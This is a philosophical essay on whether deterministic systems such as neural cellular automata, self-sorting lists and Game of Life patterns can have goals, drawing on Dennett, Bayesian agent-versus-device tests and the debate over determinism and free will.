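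In *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) tested the effect of randomness during training separately from its effect in the finished run. They trained ten rules with random skipping, using earlier results as starting points, and then switched the skipping off. All ten kept their picture, a flower or a heart, for 4,096 deterministic steps. Of another ten rules trained without skipping, only three grew an adequate picture. Four further attempts without skipping, but with smaller adjustments at each training step, all succeeded, so even in training the randomness was helpful but not essential.

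They also compared three kinds of training, all with random skipping. Thirty rules, ten of each kind, grew good pictures at first, but they differed in what happened later:

| Starting points in training | On target after 4,096 steps | Damage repaired, flower | Damage repaired, heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single cell only | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Earlier results as well | 10 of 10 | −7% | +4% |
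| Earlier results, some of them damaged | 10 of 10 | +85% | +99% |

The percentages give the average share of the error caused by damage that disappeared within 80 steps, and a minus sign means that the error grew. These results are the clearest evidence for the causal claim. They also limit Risi's explanation, because all thirty rules were trained with random skipping, but only those also trained on damage repaired it reliably. The middle group kept its pictures intact but hardly repaired them when damaged, so a picture, like state 4 of the four-state map, can stay as it is without being one that the system returns to.

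In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) retrained the growing picture of a gecko as a fully deterministic system, with every cell updating at every step and with damage included in the training. All three of their versions kept the gecko's shape and restored it after large disturbances. The picture looks still, but its underlying numbers keep moving in tiny cycles or near-cycles. After a large disturbance, the automaton can also end up in a second, separate mode. Whether it returns to "the same" state therefore depends on how coarsely we describe it, and a description by colours alone may miss a difference in the hidden numbers.

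Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, replaced the neural network with logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each finished rule is an ordinary digital circuit. One of their circuits makes a checkerboard and needs only five gates. The researchers disabled a large group of cells, then switched them on again, and the checkerboard repaired itself although its training had included no damage. (They also grew a lizard from a seed, but report no damage test for it.)

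But every training run had started from a random arrangement of cells, which is much further from the target than a checkerboard with a scrambled patch. A deterministic system develops the same way from a given state whether a disturbance produced that state or the run began there. Training on varied starts can therefore teach the circuit to repair damage, even if no pattern was ever disturbed during training.

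### Sorting a list with broken elements

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, experimented on systems that had no such training. They took three standard methods of sorting numbers and changed two things. Each number in the list now runs the method itself, with no central program moving the numbers. Some numbers are also "frozen". A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but other numbers can swap places with it. An immovable one stays where it is.

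In their version of bubble sort, each number compares itself with its neighbours and changes places with one if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, each number tries for a particular position, at first the leftmost. If a smaller number is already there, it tries the next position to the right. The researchers counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one on its left. These are the average errors left at the end of 100 runs:

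| Frozen numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

All the self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that a list sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered. They compared this with going round an obstacle and called it delayed gratification. To measure it, they subtracted the temporary loss of order from the later gain and divided the result by the loss. For bubble sort, this index rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. They took the rise as evidence that the lists were responding to obstacles and not moving at random, since a random walk would go backwards just as often without obstacles.

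They regard these as unexpected competences that nobody wrote into the code, and they stress that the methods involve no randomness. The rules contain none, but the program runs each number as a separate thread, and the computer determines which thread acts next. The order of the moves therefore depends on something outside the list, although a fixed order would remove this dependence.

### Does it all just follow from the code?

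The lists do only what their code makes them do. Zhang and colleagues accept this, writing that there is "no magic here", but reply that we may still need other concepts to predict and use such behaviour. Put so generally, the point gives a sceptic little reason to deny that the lists have goals. It can't distinguish sorting lists from cats, because in a deterministic world everything follows from the laws and the starting state, including the torpedo's turns and a cat's wait at a mousehole.

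The sceptic does better by looking at how the numbers come about. In bubble sort, numbers only ever change places with a neighbour, so nothing can pass an immovable number. It acts as a wall. The numbers on each side sort themselves separately, which usually leaves a larger number just to its left and a smaller one just to its right, and so two errors. The exceptions are cases where the frozen number is larger than everything on its left or smaller than everything on its right. In a randomly ordered list of 100, with the frozen number equally likely to be anywhere, the expected number of errors is:

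2 × (1 − (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100)/100) ≈ 1.90

Zhang and colleagues measured 1.91. In selection sort, numbers can jump over the frozen one, so all the others end up in order and only the frozen one is out of place. That makes one error, and they measured 1.00. A frozen number that others can move leaves bubble sort with no errors, because every neighbouring pair still contains at least one working number that can start the exchange. In each case, a few lines of reasoning about neighbours predict the result without referring to a goal.

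Whether sorting shows delayed gratification also depends on how we count errors. The researchers counted neighbours in the wrong order. By that measure, the list 2, 4, 1, 3, with nothing frozen, has one error, since 4 comes just before 1. Bubble sort may exchange these two, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and two errors. Two more exchanges give 1, 2, 3, 4, so the list got worse before it got better. But if we count *all* the pairs in the wrong order, the list had three at the start, then two, then one, then none. Every exchange in bubble sort removes exactly one such pair, with or without frozen numbers, so the list never moves further from sorted order. The same is true of insertion sort, the other method in which the delayed gratification index rose with the number of frozen elements.

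Zhang and colleagues took the idea of going round obstacles from the psychologist William James, who contrasted human beings with magnets that a barrier holds apart. A list being bubble-sorted resembles the magnets if order is measured by counting how many of all its pairs are in the right order, because that count never falls. Whether the list "backtracks" therefore depends on which measure of order an observer picks, and nothing in the code gives a reason to prefer the one that shows a detour.

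The sorting lists are still goal-directed in a modest sense. Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges, and a sorting list has that ability. They add that their numbers have no feedback, because no step checks whether a move helped. This understates what the lists do, since each number is still compared with its neighbours after it moves, and a swap removes the difference that caused it. The lists therefore correct errors locally, without using information about the overall order.

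Their other surprising result is harder to connect with goals. When they mixed numbers that followed different sorting methods in one list, numbers with the same method tended to cluster partway through the sorting. With bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours of the same kind rose from 0.5 to 0.72, against a peak of 0.65 in a control where the two kinds differed only in name. The researchers suggest that the methods' different speeds may explain the clustering. They also describe such behaviours as aiming for a particular value, but they didn't run the test that robustness accounts require, which is to break up the clusters and see whether they form again.

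### What a history of damage adds

The checkerboard, O2u, the creatures found at random and the sorting lists all withstand disturbances that nothing in their past specifically prepared them for. If goal-directedness is defined by feedback or robustness, they therefore count against the claim that a system must have been disturbed in the past to have goals. Past damage affects how a deterministic system would respond to new damage only by changing its rule or its state.

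Suppose someone types 8,000 numbers at random and happens to reproduce the parameters of a flower that learned to repair itself. Zuo and colleagues could run this copy beside the original, make the same cut in both, and watch them regrow in the same way, cell by cell. It would be strange to say that only one of them was heading back towards a flower.

The typed copy is another Swampman, so someone who explains function by history can still say that the trained parameters are *for* repair and the copy's are not. But the trained flower's history differs from an animal's. Kenneth Stanley, who studies natural and simulated evolution, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that nobody showed evolution an ideal fish to copy. A program compared every flower with a picture the researchers had chosen. If that picture had shown a flower with a hole in it, the same training would have produced a rule that restores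 the hole.

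## A chess player built in the Game of Life: goals in the system or in the description

An observer can describe a damaged flower's regrowth as cells applying a rule to their neighbours or as a flower repairing itself. Only the second description mentions an end, so the end might be only a convenience for the observer. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) imagined a Game of Life grid that plays chess, for which the two descriptions differ much more.

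### Three ways to predict one grid

Life can carry out any computation, so some starting pattern runs a chess program. Dennett imagines a program that plays against itself and uses streams of gliders to carry its symbols. To show how enormous the pattern would be, he cites William Poundstone's calculation that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze.

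An observer can predict this grid in three ways, which Dennett calls stances:

- From the *physical stance*, the observer applies Life's rule to every cell. This never fails, but takes a huge amount of work.
- From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that each part does what it is built to do, so that an eater absorbs gliders and a tape reader reads its tape. This is quicker, but it fails if stray cells break a part.
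- From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the whole as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They ask which move would be best for White, then work out which stream of gliders represents that move. This is quicker still, but it also fails when the program plays badly.

The grid is deterministic, so the physical stance leaves nothing uncertain. The design and intentional stances save effort. Dennett compares finding White's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The intentional stance requires the observer to consider moves that the program won't make. Those moves are possible under the rules of chess, but the grid still has only one future.

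### When a pattern counts as real

To explain what it means for the chess player to be "really there", Dennett starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. The least efficient description, the bit map, lists every dot. If each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few errors, a description that states the pattern and lists the exceptions is much shorter. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone finds that description.

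The description must belong to a general method. Someone could name one picture "F" and transmit it as a single letter, but a system that named every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

A Life grid passes this test even without the chess. The rule and the starting state together reproduce the grid's whole history, and they are far shorter than a list of every cell at every step. The chess description leaves out most of the cells, and its main advantage over the rule is easier prediction. Dennett accepts descriptions that omit detail, and he stresses how much calculation a prediction takes. But having a description shorter than the full list can't be what makes a pattern a goal, because the laws of any simple deterministic world also give a short description of its history.

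### Is the goal only "as if"?

Several philosophers think successful prediction shows less than Dennett claims. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the head, written in an inner language, and Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of its beholders. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete.

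Dennett replies to Rorty that predicting people's actions from their beliefs and desires works far better than chance, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. This reply is convincing because someone who knew that the grid was playing chess could win bets about which gliders would appear next, and the observers' agreement with one another has no effect on the gliders.

Fodor's view is harder to answer with successful predictions. If a second grid replays a recorded game, stored as a long train of gliders, the intentional stance predicts both grids equally well. The two would differ only if someone changed the position of a piece, because the program would look for a new move and the recording would continue as before. Dennett argues that a system can follow a sensible rule without containing a statement of it, as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamics. That seems right, provided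 the system would also follow the rule in other situations, as robustness accounts require.

Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018) draws the opposite lesson from Life, that conventional computers could never be intelligent in the strong sense. If the reason is that Life's rule is too simple, the same argument would rule out thinking in brains, since thinking doesn't appear in the laws that govern neurons either. In any case, the chess player could aim at checkmate without understanding chess. It is more doubtful that checkmate is the grid's *own* goal, because a programmer chose it and the grid is no worse off if it loses.

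### A stone that "wants" to lie still

Dennett's test also has to deal with contrived goals. A deterministic system does exactly one thing in each situation *s*. Call it *π*(*s*), and score each possible action *a* as follows:

*u*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *π*(*s*), and 0 otherwise

By this score, whatever the system does is the best thing it could have done. A stone on a hillside that earns a point for every second it lies still gets every point. If someone kicks it and it rolls four metres, we can revise the score to reward lying still except when kicked, and then rolling four metres. No behaviour could count against a goal assigned this way, so behaving optimally for *some* goal can't be enough for a system to have a goal.

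We could write down the stone's contrived goal only because we already knew what the stone would do. Like the name "F" for a single picture, this goal has all its information in the label. But "checkmate" is a short description that predicts moves in positions nobody has examined. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar point about a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the path directly.

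In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a "cheese-craving stone" that takes the place of a mouse in a maze. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. They discuss a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues under which a system can't be directed towards a score that it can't affect. This excludes the stone's craving for cheese, but not contrived goals for things that move, such as a clockwork toy that "wants" to take exactly the steps it takes. To exclude those, we need a way to compare the goal with a plain description of the mechanism.

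### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes's theorem, which tells an observer how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Their observer sees a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and considers two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Let *M*_d and *M*_g be the probabilities that the device family and the agent family give to the observed outputs. If the observer starts with no preference between the families, then:

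P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. Devices chose each move according to the last move and whatever was directly in front. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction:

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
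|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| At random, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1.

For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to hypotheses that take longer to describe. The goal hypothesis for the clockwork toy then has no advantage over the device hypothesis, because "it wants to do whatever this mechanism does" has to include a description of the mechanism. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the board without searching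 ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

Length alone, though, can favour the agent hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, because a device hypothesis can contain a general program for working out what an agent would do. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a weighting that penalises long calculations. The chess grid needs the same correction, because Life's rule is short but slow to apply.

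The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device family scored 64.49 and agents with a fixed goal scored 92.14, so the path looked more like a device's. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent family scored 30.30, and the same path looked more like an agent's. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective in this way.

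Their method also judges only the path, so a triangle replaying a recording would get the same score as one steering towards a balloon.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, look inside the system instead. Suppose a machine in state *m* receives an input *i* and moves to state *m*′. An observer proposes a reading *ψ*, which treats each state as a set of beliefs about some hidden fact *h*, together with a model of how such facts produce inputs. The reading is consistent if the machine's next state always stands for the belief that Bayes's theorem prescribes. For a deterministic machine, this means:

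*ψ*(*h* | *m*′) = *ψ*(*h*, *i* | *m*) / *ψ*(*i* | *m*)

The denominator on the right, *ψ*(*i* | *m*), is the probability of input *i* under the reading when the machine is in state *m*. The numerator is the joint probability of that input and the hidden fact. The condition applies only to inputs that are possible under the reading.

One of their examples is a deterministic counter that takes heads or tails as input and stores only *d*, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the hidden fact is which of two coins someone is tossing, the first of which lands heads two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. Let state *d* stand for odds of 2ᵈ to 1 in favour of the first coin.

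At *d* = 1 the odds are 2 to 1, so the probability of the first coin is 2/3. The probability that it is the first coin and lands heads is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the total probability of heads is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. After heads, Bayes's theorem therefore gives a belief of 4/5 in the first coin. This matches the counter, which moves to *d* = 2, or odds of 4 to 1. After tails, the theorem gives 1/2, and the counter moves to *d* = 0, which stands for even odds. A counter that went up by one at every toss couldn't be read this way, because tails would then strengthen the belief in the coin that favours heads.

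Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose actions without fully knowing the situation, and the situation and the action together determine its reward. Let *ω*(*m*) be the machine's output in state *m*, and let *π*\* be the policy that maximises expected reward over time. The machine must also satisfy:

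*ω*(*m*) = *π*\*(*ψ*(*m*))

Suppose the counter has a lamp that shows green when *d* is zero or more and red when *d* is negative. Under the reading, the counter earns one point whenever the lamp is green and the coin is the first, or the lamp is red and the coin is the second. The lamp doesn't affect the tosses, so the best policy is to show the colour for the more probable coin, which the counter does. At *d* = 0 both colours are equally good. We can therefore consistently read the counter as an agent trying to identify the coin.

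None of this requires chance in the machine or its surroundings. The probabilities are part of how we read the machine, so clockwork could toss the coins. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input to a finite machine could take it from any state to any other, its only readings would be trivial ones, in which all states stand for the same belief. A nontrivial reading therefore requires some transitions to be impossible, as some always are in a deterministic machine with more than one state.

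The beliefs don't have to be true either. Biehl and Virgo separate consistency, which depends only on the machine, from correctness, which also depends on its surroundings. So we can interpret the inner states of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole as a belief that a mouse is there, and its waiting as the best response to that belief.

### When several readings fit

The same counter also fits a reading in which one coin lands heads three quarters of the time and the other one quarter. State *d* then stands for odds of 3ᵈ to 1, and the lamp still follows the best policy. So state 1 stands for a two-thirds probability of the first coin on the earlier reading and a three-quarters probability on this one.

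Some goals are inconsistent with the machine's behaviour. Suppose the reading gave ten points for a correct green and only one for a correct red. Green would then be the better choice at *d* = −1 under the first pair of coins, but the lamp is red, which rules out that goal. However, if the reward is the same whatever the lamp shows, every output is optimal. Consistency therefore doesn't rule out trivial goals, and the definition needs an additional test, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison.

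Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine together with a reading of it. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics can't determine a single correct reading, but leave open whether a designer's intention or natural selection could. If history does determine the correct reading, two identical counters could have different beliefs because engineers built them for different coins, and a counter that formed by accident would, like Swampman, have no such history to fix its beliefs.

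Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about what someone believes. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions are equally good over the long run, but they disagree in some crucial cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Donald Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more serious, since Brown and Jones would sometimes make different bets. In a deterministic world, Ella's complete physical state would settle who wins each bet, but on Dennett's view it still wouldn't settle which of them had described her real beliefs.

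Such cases suggest that a question about a system's beliefs or goals can be too precise for anything in the system to settle. They don't make goals imaginary, though. On both interpretations, the counter tracks which coin is more likely, and neither interpretation would fit a counter that went up at every toss.

Later work relies less on internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) continues this study of "as-if" agency, and its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's externally observable behaviour. This is closer to Dennett, who looks for the pattern in what a system does.

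A machine with inputs must also have a boundary. Biehl and Virgo point out that we may first need to explain how to pick such a machine out of a causally closed universe. On the chess grid, someone has to decide which part of the grid counts as the player. The grid as a whole receives no inputs, so although we can interpret its states as beliefs, no evidence could change them.

### Wolfram's test of minimality

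In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram asks how anyone could tell that a cellular automaton was created for a purpose. He compares two automata, each a single row of cells. Under rule 254, a cell becomes black if it or either neighbour is black, so one black cell grows into a steadily widening block. Rule 30 also produces a widening pattern, but fills it with irregular detail. If the purpose was to make a pattern that widens evenly, rule 254 is the more plausible design because it does little else. Wolfram therefore suggests that one sign of a purpose might be that the system is the minimal one that achieves it.

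Wolfram has doubts about this himself. Traditional engineering rarely produces systems that are close to minimal, although he expects more advanced technology to come closer. He also thinks we can never tell for certain from a system alone whether someone made it for a purpose. Even rule 30 turned out to be useful for generating sequences that appear random. He adds that we can always describe it by its mechanism instead.

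Rule 30 is the most damaging example for the proposal. Its irregular detail is superfluous if its purpose is to widen but essential if its purpose is to look random, so we can't apply the test until we have proposed a purpose. The stone passes easily because it only lies still, while the heart does worse because it thumps as well as pumps. Minimality may be some evidence that a system had a designer, but it is little evidence that the system pursues anything.

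### What tests for goals assume

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly discuss tests for hidden goals in AI systems, but their examples are more general. A behavioural test compares a mouse's choices with the best choices for reaching some cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero even for a mouse that is searching. The 1943 definition failed in much the same way with the cat at the empty mousehole.

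Another problem is how precisely to specify the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition.

A mechanistic test involves looking for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different arrangements of weights can achieve the same goal. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

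The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the task a network had learned was hard to read off from its weights. This doesn't show that the weights failed to determine the task, since they determine the network's response to every input, and anyone could identify the task by running the network on examples. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the classifiers' own limits might explain the result, though both linear and non-linear classifiers failed.

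Their argument about how finely to specify goals is stronger, but further tests can rule out some descriptions. If the mouse ignores yellow wax, it isn't simply after yellow things. Others may still fit equally well after every such test, as the two pairs of coins fit the counter.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. That relation can still be objective, because the counter's transitions determine whether a reading of the counter fits, even though an observer chooses which reading to try.

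## A simulated creature that avoids harm: whether determinism removes the alternatives

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess program running on a Game of Life grid treats it as choosing among moves, although the grid has only one possible future. If pursuing a goal requires alternatives that are really open, no deterministic system pursues goals, even if treating it as making choices is a good way to predict its behaviour. Dennett tried to answer this objection in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), using the example of Game of Life creatures that avoid harm.

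### Creatures that dodge

People who design large Life patterns usually think about gliders, eaters and other patterns with known powers rather than single cells, and they worry about stray patterns that might wreck their work. The philosopher Helen Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, explains that this interested Dennett because a creation lasts longer if it can absorb an attacker, deflect it, move out of its way or repair the damage afterwards.

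A creature needs a warning to move out of the way. It can't see a glider coming, because nothing on the grid works like light, but if an attack consists of two gliders, one far behind the other, the first could provide the warning. Suppose the first glider hits a block some distance in front of the creature. The debris sets off machinery that shifts the creature sideways, and the second glider passes through the place where the creature had been. Every step follows from Life's rule and the starting state.

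Dennett argues from such creatures to a conclusion about determinism:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain creatures that avoid harms.
2. Whatever a creature avoids is avoidable.
3. "Inevitable" means "unavoidable", so not everything in those worlds is inevitable.
4. Determinism therefore doesn't imply inevitability.

In an interview with Reason, he also separated determinism from fatalism, which he called "determinism with you left out".

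Conrad, an imaginary critic in the book, objects that real avoidance changes something that was going to happen into something that doesn't. The second glider was never going to hit the creature, because the starting state ensured that it would miss. Dennett replies that the same is true of a baseball you dodge. It was never going to hit you, because it caused you to dodge, and yet you avoided it.

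This seems right, because Conrad asks for too much. If "was going to happen" means "will in fact happen", nobody can avoid it, even in a world full of chance. If it means that the glider would have hit the creature had the creature stayed put, the creature did avoid the collision. We could check this by deleting the outlying block from the starting grid and running it again.

Steward accepts for the sake of argument that the creature avoids the glider, but attacks the third step. Dennett's opponents are incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will. They think the dodge was inevitable, not the collision, which never happened. To show that the dodge wasn't inevitable, Dennett has to add that the collision could have happened instead, so his argument depends on what "could have" means.

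### Similar conditions or identical ones

The philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it, with conditions exactly as they were. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, a later version of a chapter from 2002, analyse his claim using possible worlds. In their simplest model, a possible world is a function that gives each point of space, at each time, the value 1 if it contains matter and 0 if it doesn't. A history of the Life grid is an even simpler function of the same kind, with *f*(*x*, *y*, *t*) = 1 when a cell is live. Austin's claim then becomes:

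"Austin could have holed the putt" is true if he holes it in at least one world in the set *X*

Whether a golfer who missed a putt could have holed it depends on which worlds belong to *X*. If *X* includes every possible world, even a very bad golfer could have holed it, since in some worlds he has had years of lessons. If *X* includes only worlds identical to ours just before the putt, determinism leaves only our world in the set, and there he misses. Taylor and Dennett want *X* to contain worlds very similar to ours but not all identical to it.

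There are good reasons not to consider only identical conditions when judging what something can do. According to Steward, Dennett points out that on that test a steamship travelling at 20 knots can't do 25. Austin himself added that "further experiments" might confirm that he could have holed the putt he missed. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that this makes no sense if only identical conditions count, because any further putt takes place in slightly different ones.

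Taylor and Dennett also discuss two computers that play chess. In a passage quoted on Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they remark that a computer's "random" digits are the same every time it reboots. If one program loses a game, replaying it from the same state therefore produces the same loss. To find out how good the program is, we have to vary the conditions. Taylor and Dennett conclude that adding chance to the universe would add no worthwhile possibilities or competences.

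Suppose we run the Life creature from 1,000 slightly different starting grids, and it escapes the glider in 990 of them. We can then say that the glider could have hit the creature, meaning that it does in ten of the runs, and that the creature is good at dodging, meaning that it escapes in the rest. Robustness accounts also compare what happens from varied starts, so a creature can be robust even if it never actually has to dodge anything.

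Steward objects that if "could have" has two senses, so does "inevitable". The dodge was not inevitable in one sense, because it might have failed in similar conditions, but it was inevitable in the sense that first worried people, because nothing else could have followed from the exact conditions. Dennett asks "Inevitable by whom?", since the universe as a whole isn't trying to avoid anything. Steward replies that a word's origin doesn't fix its present meaning. "Impossible" also comes from a verb about being able to do things, yet we apply it to states of affairs that nobody is trying to bring about.

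Her reply succeeds against Dennett's wording. Determinism does make the dodge inevitable in one sense, and he would do better to admit this and argue that a creature can have goals even if its dodge is inevitable in that sense.

She also thinks the analysis gets "could have" wrong. Suppose a duck quacked as Austin putted. If he holes the putt in all similar worlds where the duck is quiet, that shows he *would* have holed it without the noise. If he holes it in only some of them, that shows he *might* have, which may be true of someone with no skill at all. "He could have holed it" normally attributes an ability to Austin, and he had that ability in the actual world.

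A second Life pattern shows why this is an improvement. Suppose the pattern has no warning system and drifts aimlessly, and in a few of the 1,000 runs it drifts out of the glider's path. On Taylor and Dennett's analysis it could have escaped, but it has no ability to dodge. The two patterns differ in how they work, and the varied runs are only evidence of that difference.

Steward thinks her account of ability counts against determinism. Dennett defines determinism as the claim that there is exactly one physically possible future at any instant, and Steward concludes from this that no event a deterministic creature avoids could have happened. But she notes that some of what she says may not hold on more traditional definitions. If determinism means only that the laws and the present state entail every later state, a golfer can have the ability to hole a putt even when they entail that he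 will miss it, because a good golfer doesn't lose his skill each time he misses.

### Must an agent settle something that is still open?

Someone can have an ability without an opportunity to use it, and Steward admits that her 2006 paper covers opportunities only briefly. If determinism takes anything away, it is more likely to be opportunities than abilities. Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) argues that it takes away action altogether, including the actions of many animals:

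1. An animal acts only if something is up to it at the time, such as whether or when to move a leg.
2. Something is up to an animal only if the animal settles it by acting.
3. An animal can't settle a matter that something has already settled.
4. In a deterministic world, the past has already settled every matter.
5. A deterministic world therefore contains no actions, and so no agents.

Steward uses "settling a matter" to mean resolving a question that could still have gone different ways right up to that moment. She includes spiders among the animals that do this, and a review in Philosophy Now describes her example of Portia, a jumping spider that hunts by devious routes. Steward thinks the simplest explanation of its technique is that the future is open until Portia settles it.

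Compatibilists, who think that determinism leaves room for free will and action, can reply that "settled" changes meaning between the third premise and the fourth. Suppose that at noon the state of a deterministic house entails that its thermostat will switch on the heater at three o'clock. In one sense the matter is settled at noon, but nothing has switched on the heater yet, and the thermostat still has to do so at three. If "already settled" means that earlier states entail the outcome, the fourth premise is true but the third needs an argument. If it means that something else has already brought about the outcome, the third is true but the fourth is false.

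Pereboom, in a review of *Aspects of Agency*, says that an agent who settles which option occurs both determines which one occurs and makes the difference as to which one occurs. He credits Steward with the second part. A compatibilist can give a deterministic account of both. In Taylor and Dennett's example, Betty trips Arthur. Her tripping him is *sufficient* for his fall if he falls in every similar world where she trips him. It is *necessary* if he doesn't fall in similar worlds where she leaves him alone. They think incompatibilists often confuse these conditions. In the Life world, the starting state is sufficient for the dodge, but the creature's warning system can still make the difference, because without it the glider would have hit the creature.

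One of Steward's defences is to reject the causal theory of action, on which an action is a movement caused by the right mental events, because it seems to leave the agent with nothing to do. But some compatibilists do without that theory and define settling by what depends on the agent. In *Reply to Sarah Broadie*, Steward is inclined to concede that her critique of compatibilism is narrowly focused, a point others had also made.

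Another objection is that people sometimes act when they have no alternative. Steward replies that they still settle something, such as exactly which movement they make. She also considers the objection that only physics can show whether determinism is true, so philosophers can't refute it by pointing out that agents exist. She answers that physics may one day show whether it is true, but that it doesn't follow that nothing else could.

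These replies protect her view from some easy refutations, but they don't establish the third premise in the sense she needs. Portia's hunting is evidence of flexibility, but not of an open future, because a deterministic spider could take the same detours and abandon the same failed approaches. Anyone who feels certain that a deterministic spider wouldn't really *act* will find the premise obvious. The argument gives everyone else a reason to be careful with the word "act", but much less reason to think that determinism would make spiders impossible.

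Even if Steward's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that determinism rules out simple goal-directedness. She argues that determinism is incompatible with "two-way" powers, to do something or refrain from it, which she attributes to animals above a certain level of complexity but not to simpler substances. A torpedo can steer towards a ship without such powers. A cat pouncing on a mouse is a harder case, because if Steward is right, the pounce wouldn't be an action in a deterministic world. But the cat's body would still correct its course towards the mouse.

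### Two futures at the level of the agent

In a 2014 paper on free will and the possibility of doing otherwise, Christian List concedes more to the incompatibilists than Dennett does, because he agrees that an agent needs more than one possible future. He argues that several futures can be open to an agent even though the detailed physical state allows only one, because descriptions of agents group many physical states together. Someone's state as an agent might consist of their beliefs, aims and available options, and many different arrangements of atoms could produce it.

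A simplified version of the Life creature shows how this works. Suppose it contains a small wheel with positions 0 to 3, which advances by one position at every step and returns to 0 after 3. A glider approaches, and its distance falls by one at every step. When the distance reaches 0, the creature dodges to the left if the wheel's position is even and to the right if it is odd. The coarse description leaves out the wheel:

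| Step | History A (distance, wheel) | History B (distance, wheel) | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | Glider two steps away |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | Glider one step away |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | Glider arriving |
| 3 | Dodges left | Dodges right | Left in A, right in B |

The coarse state "glider arriving" can lead to either of two dodges, even though each detailed state has exactly one successor. On List's view, an option is possible for an agent if some detailed history with the same agent-level past includes it. If this coarse description is the right one for the creature, both dodges are therefore possible for it. His view combines determinism, which incompatibilists reject, with the alternatives they require.

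The coarse state doesn't determine which way the creature will dodge. Someone who checks the wheel's position can predict the dodge, but that knowledge doesn't change how the coarse states relate to the rule. A sceptic who puts this down to ignorance alone is therefore not quite correct.

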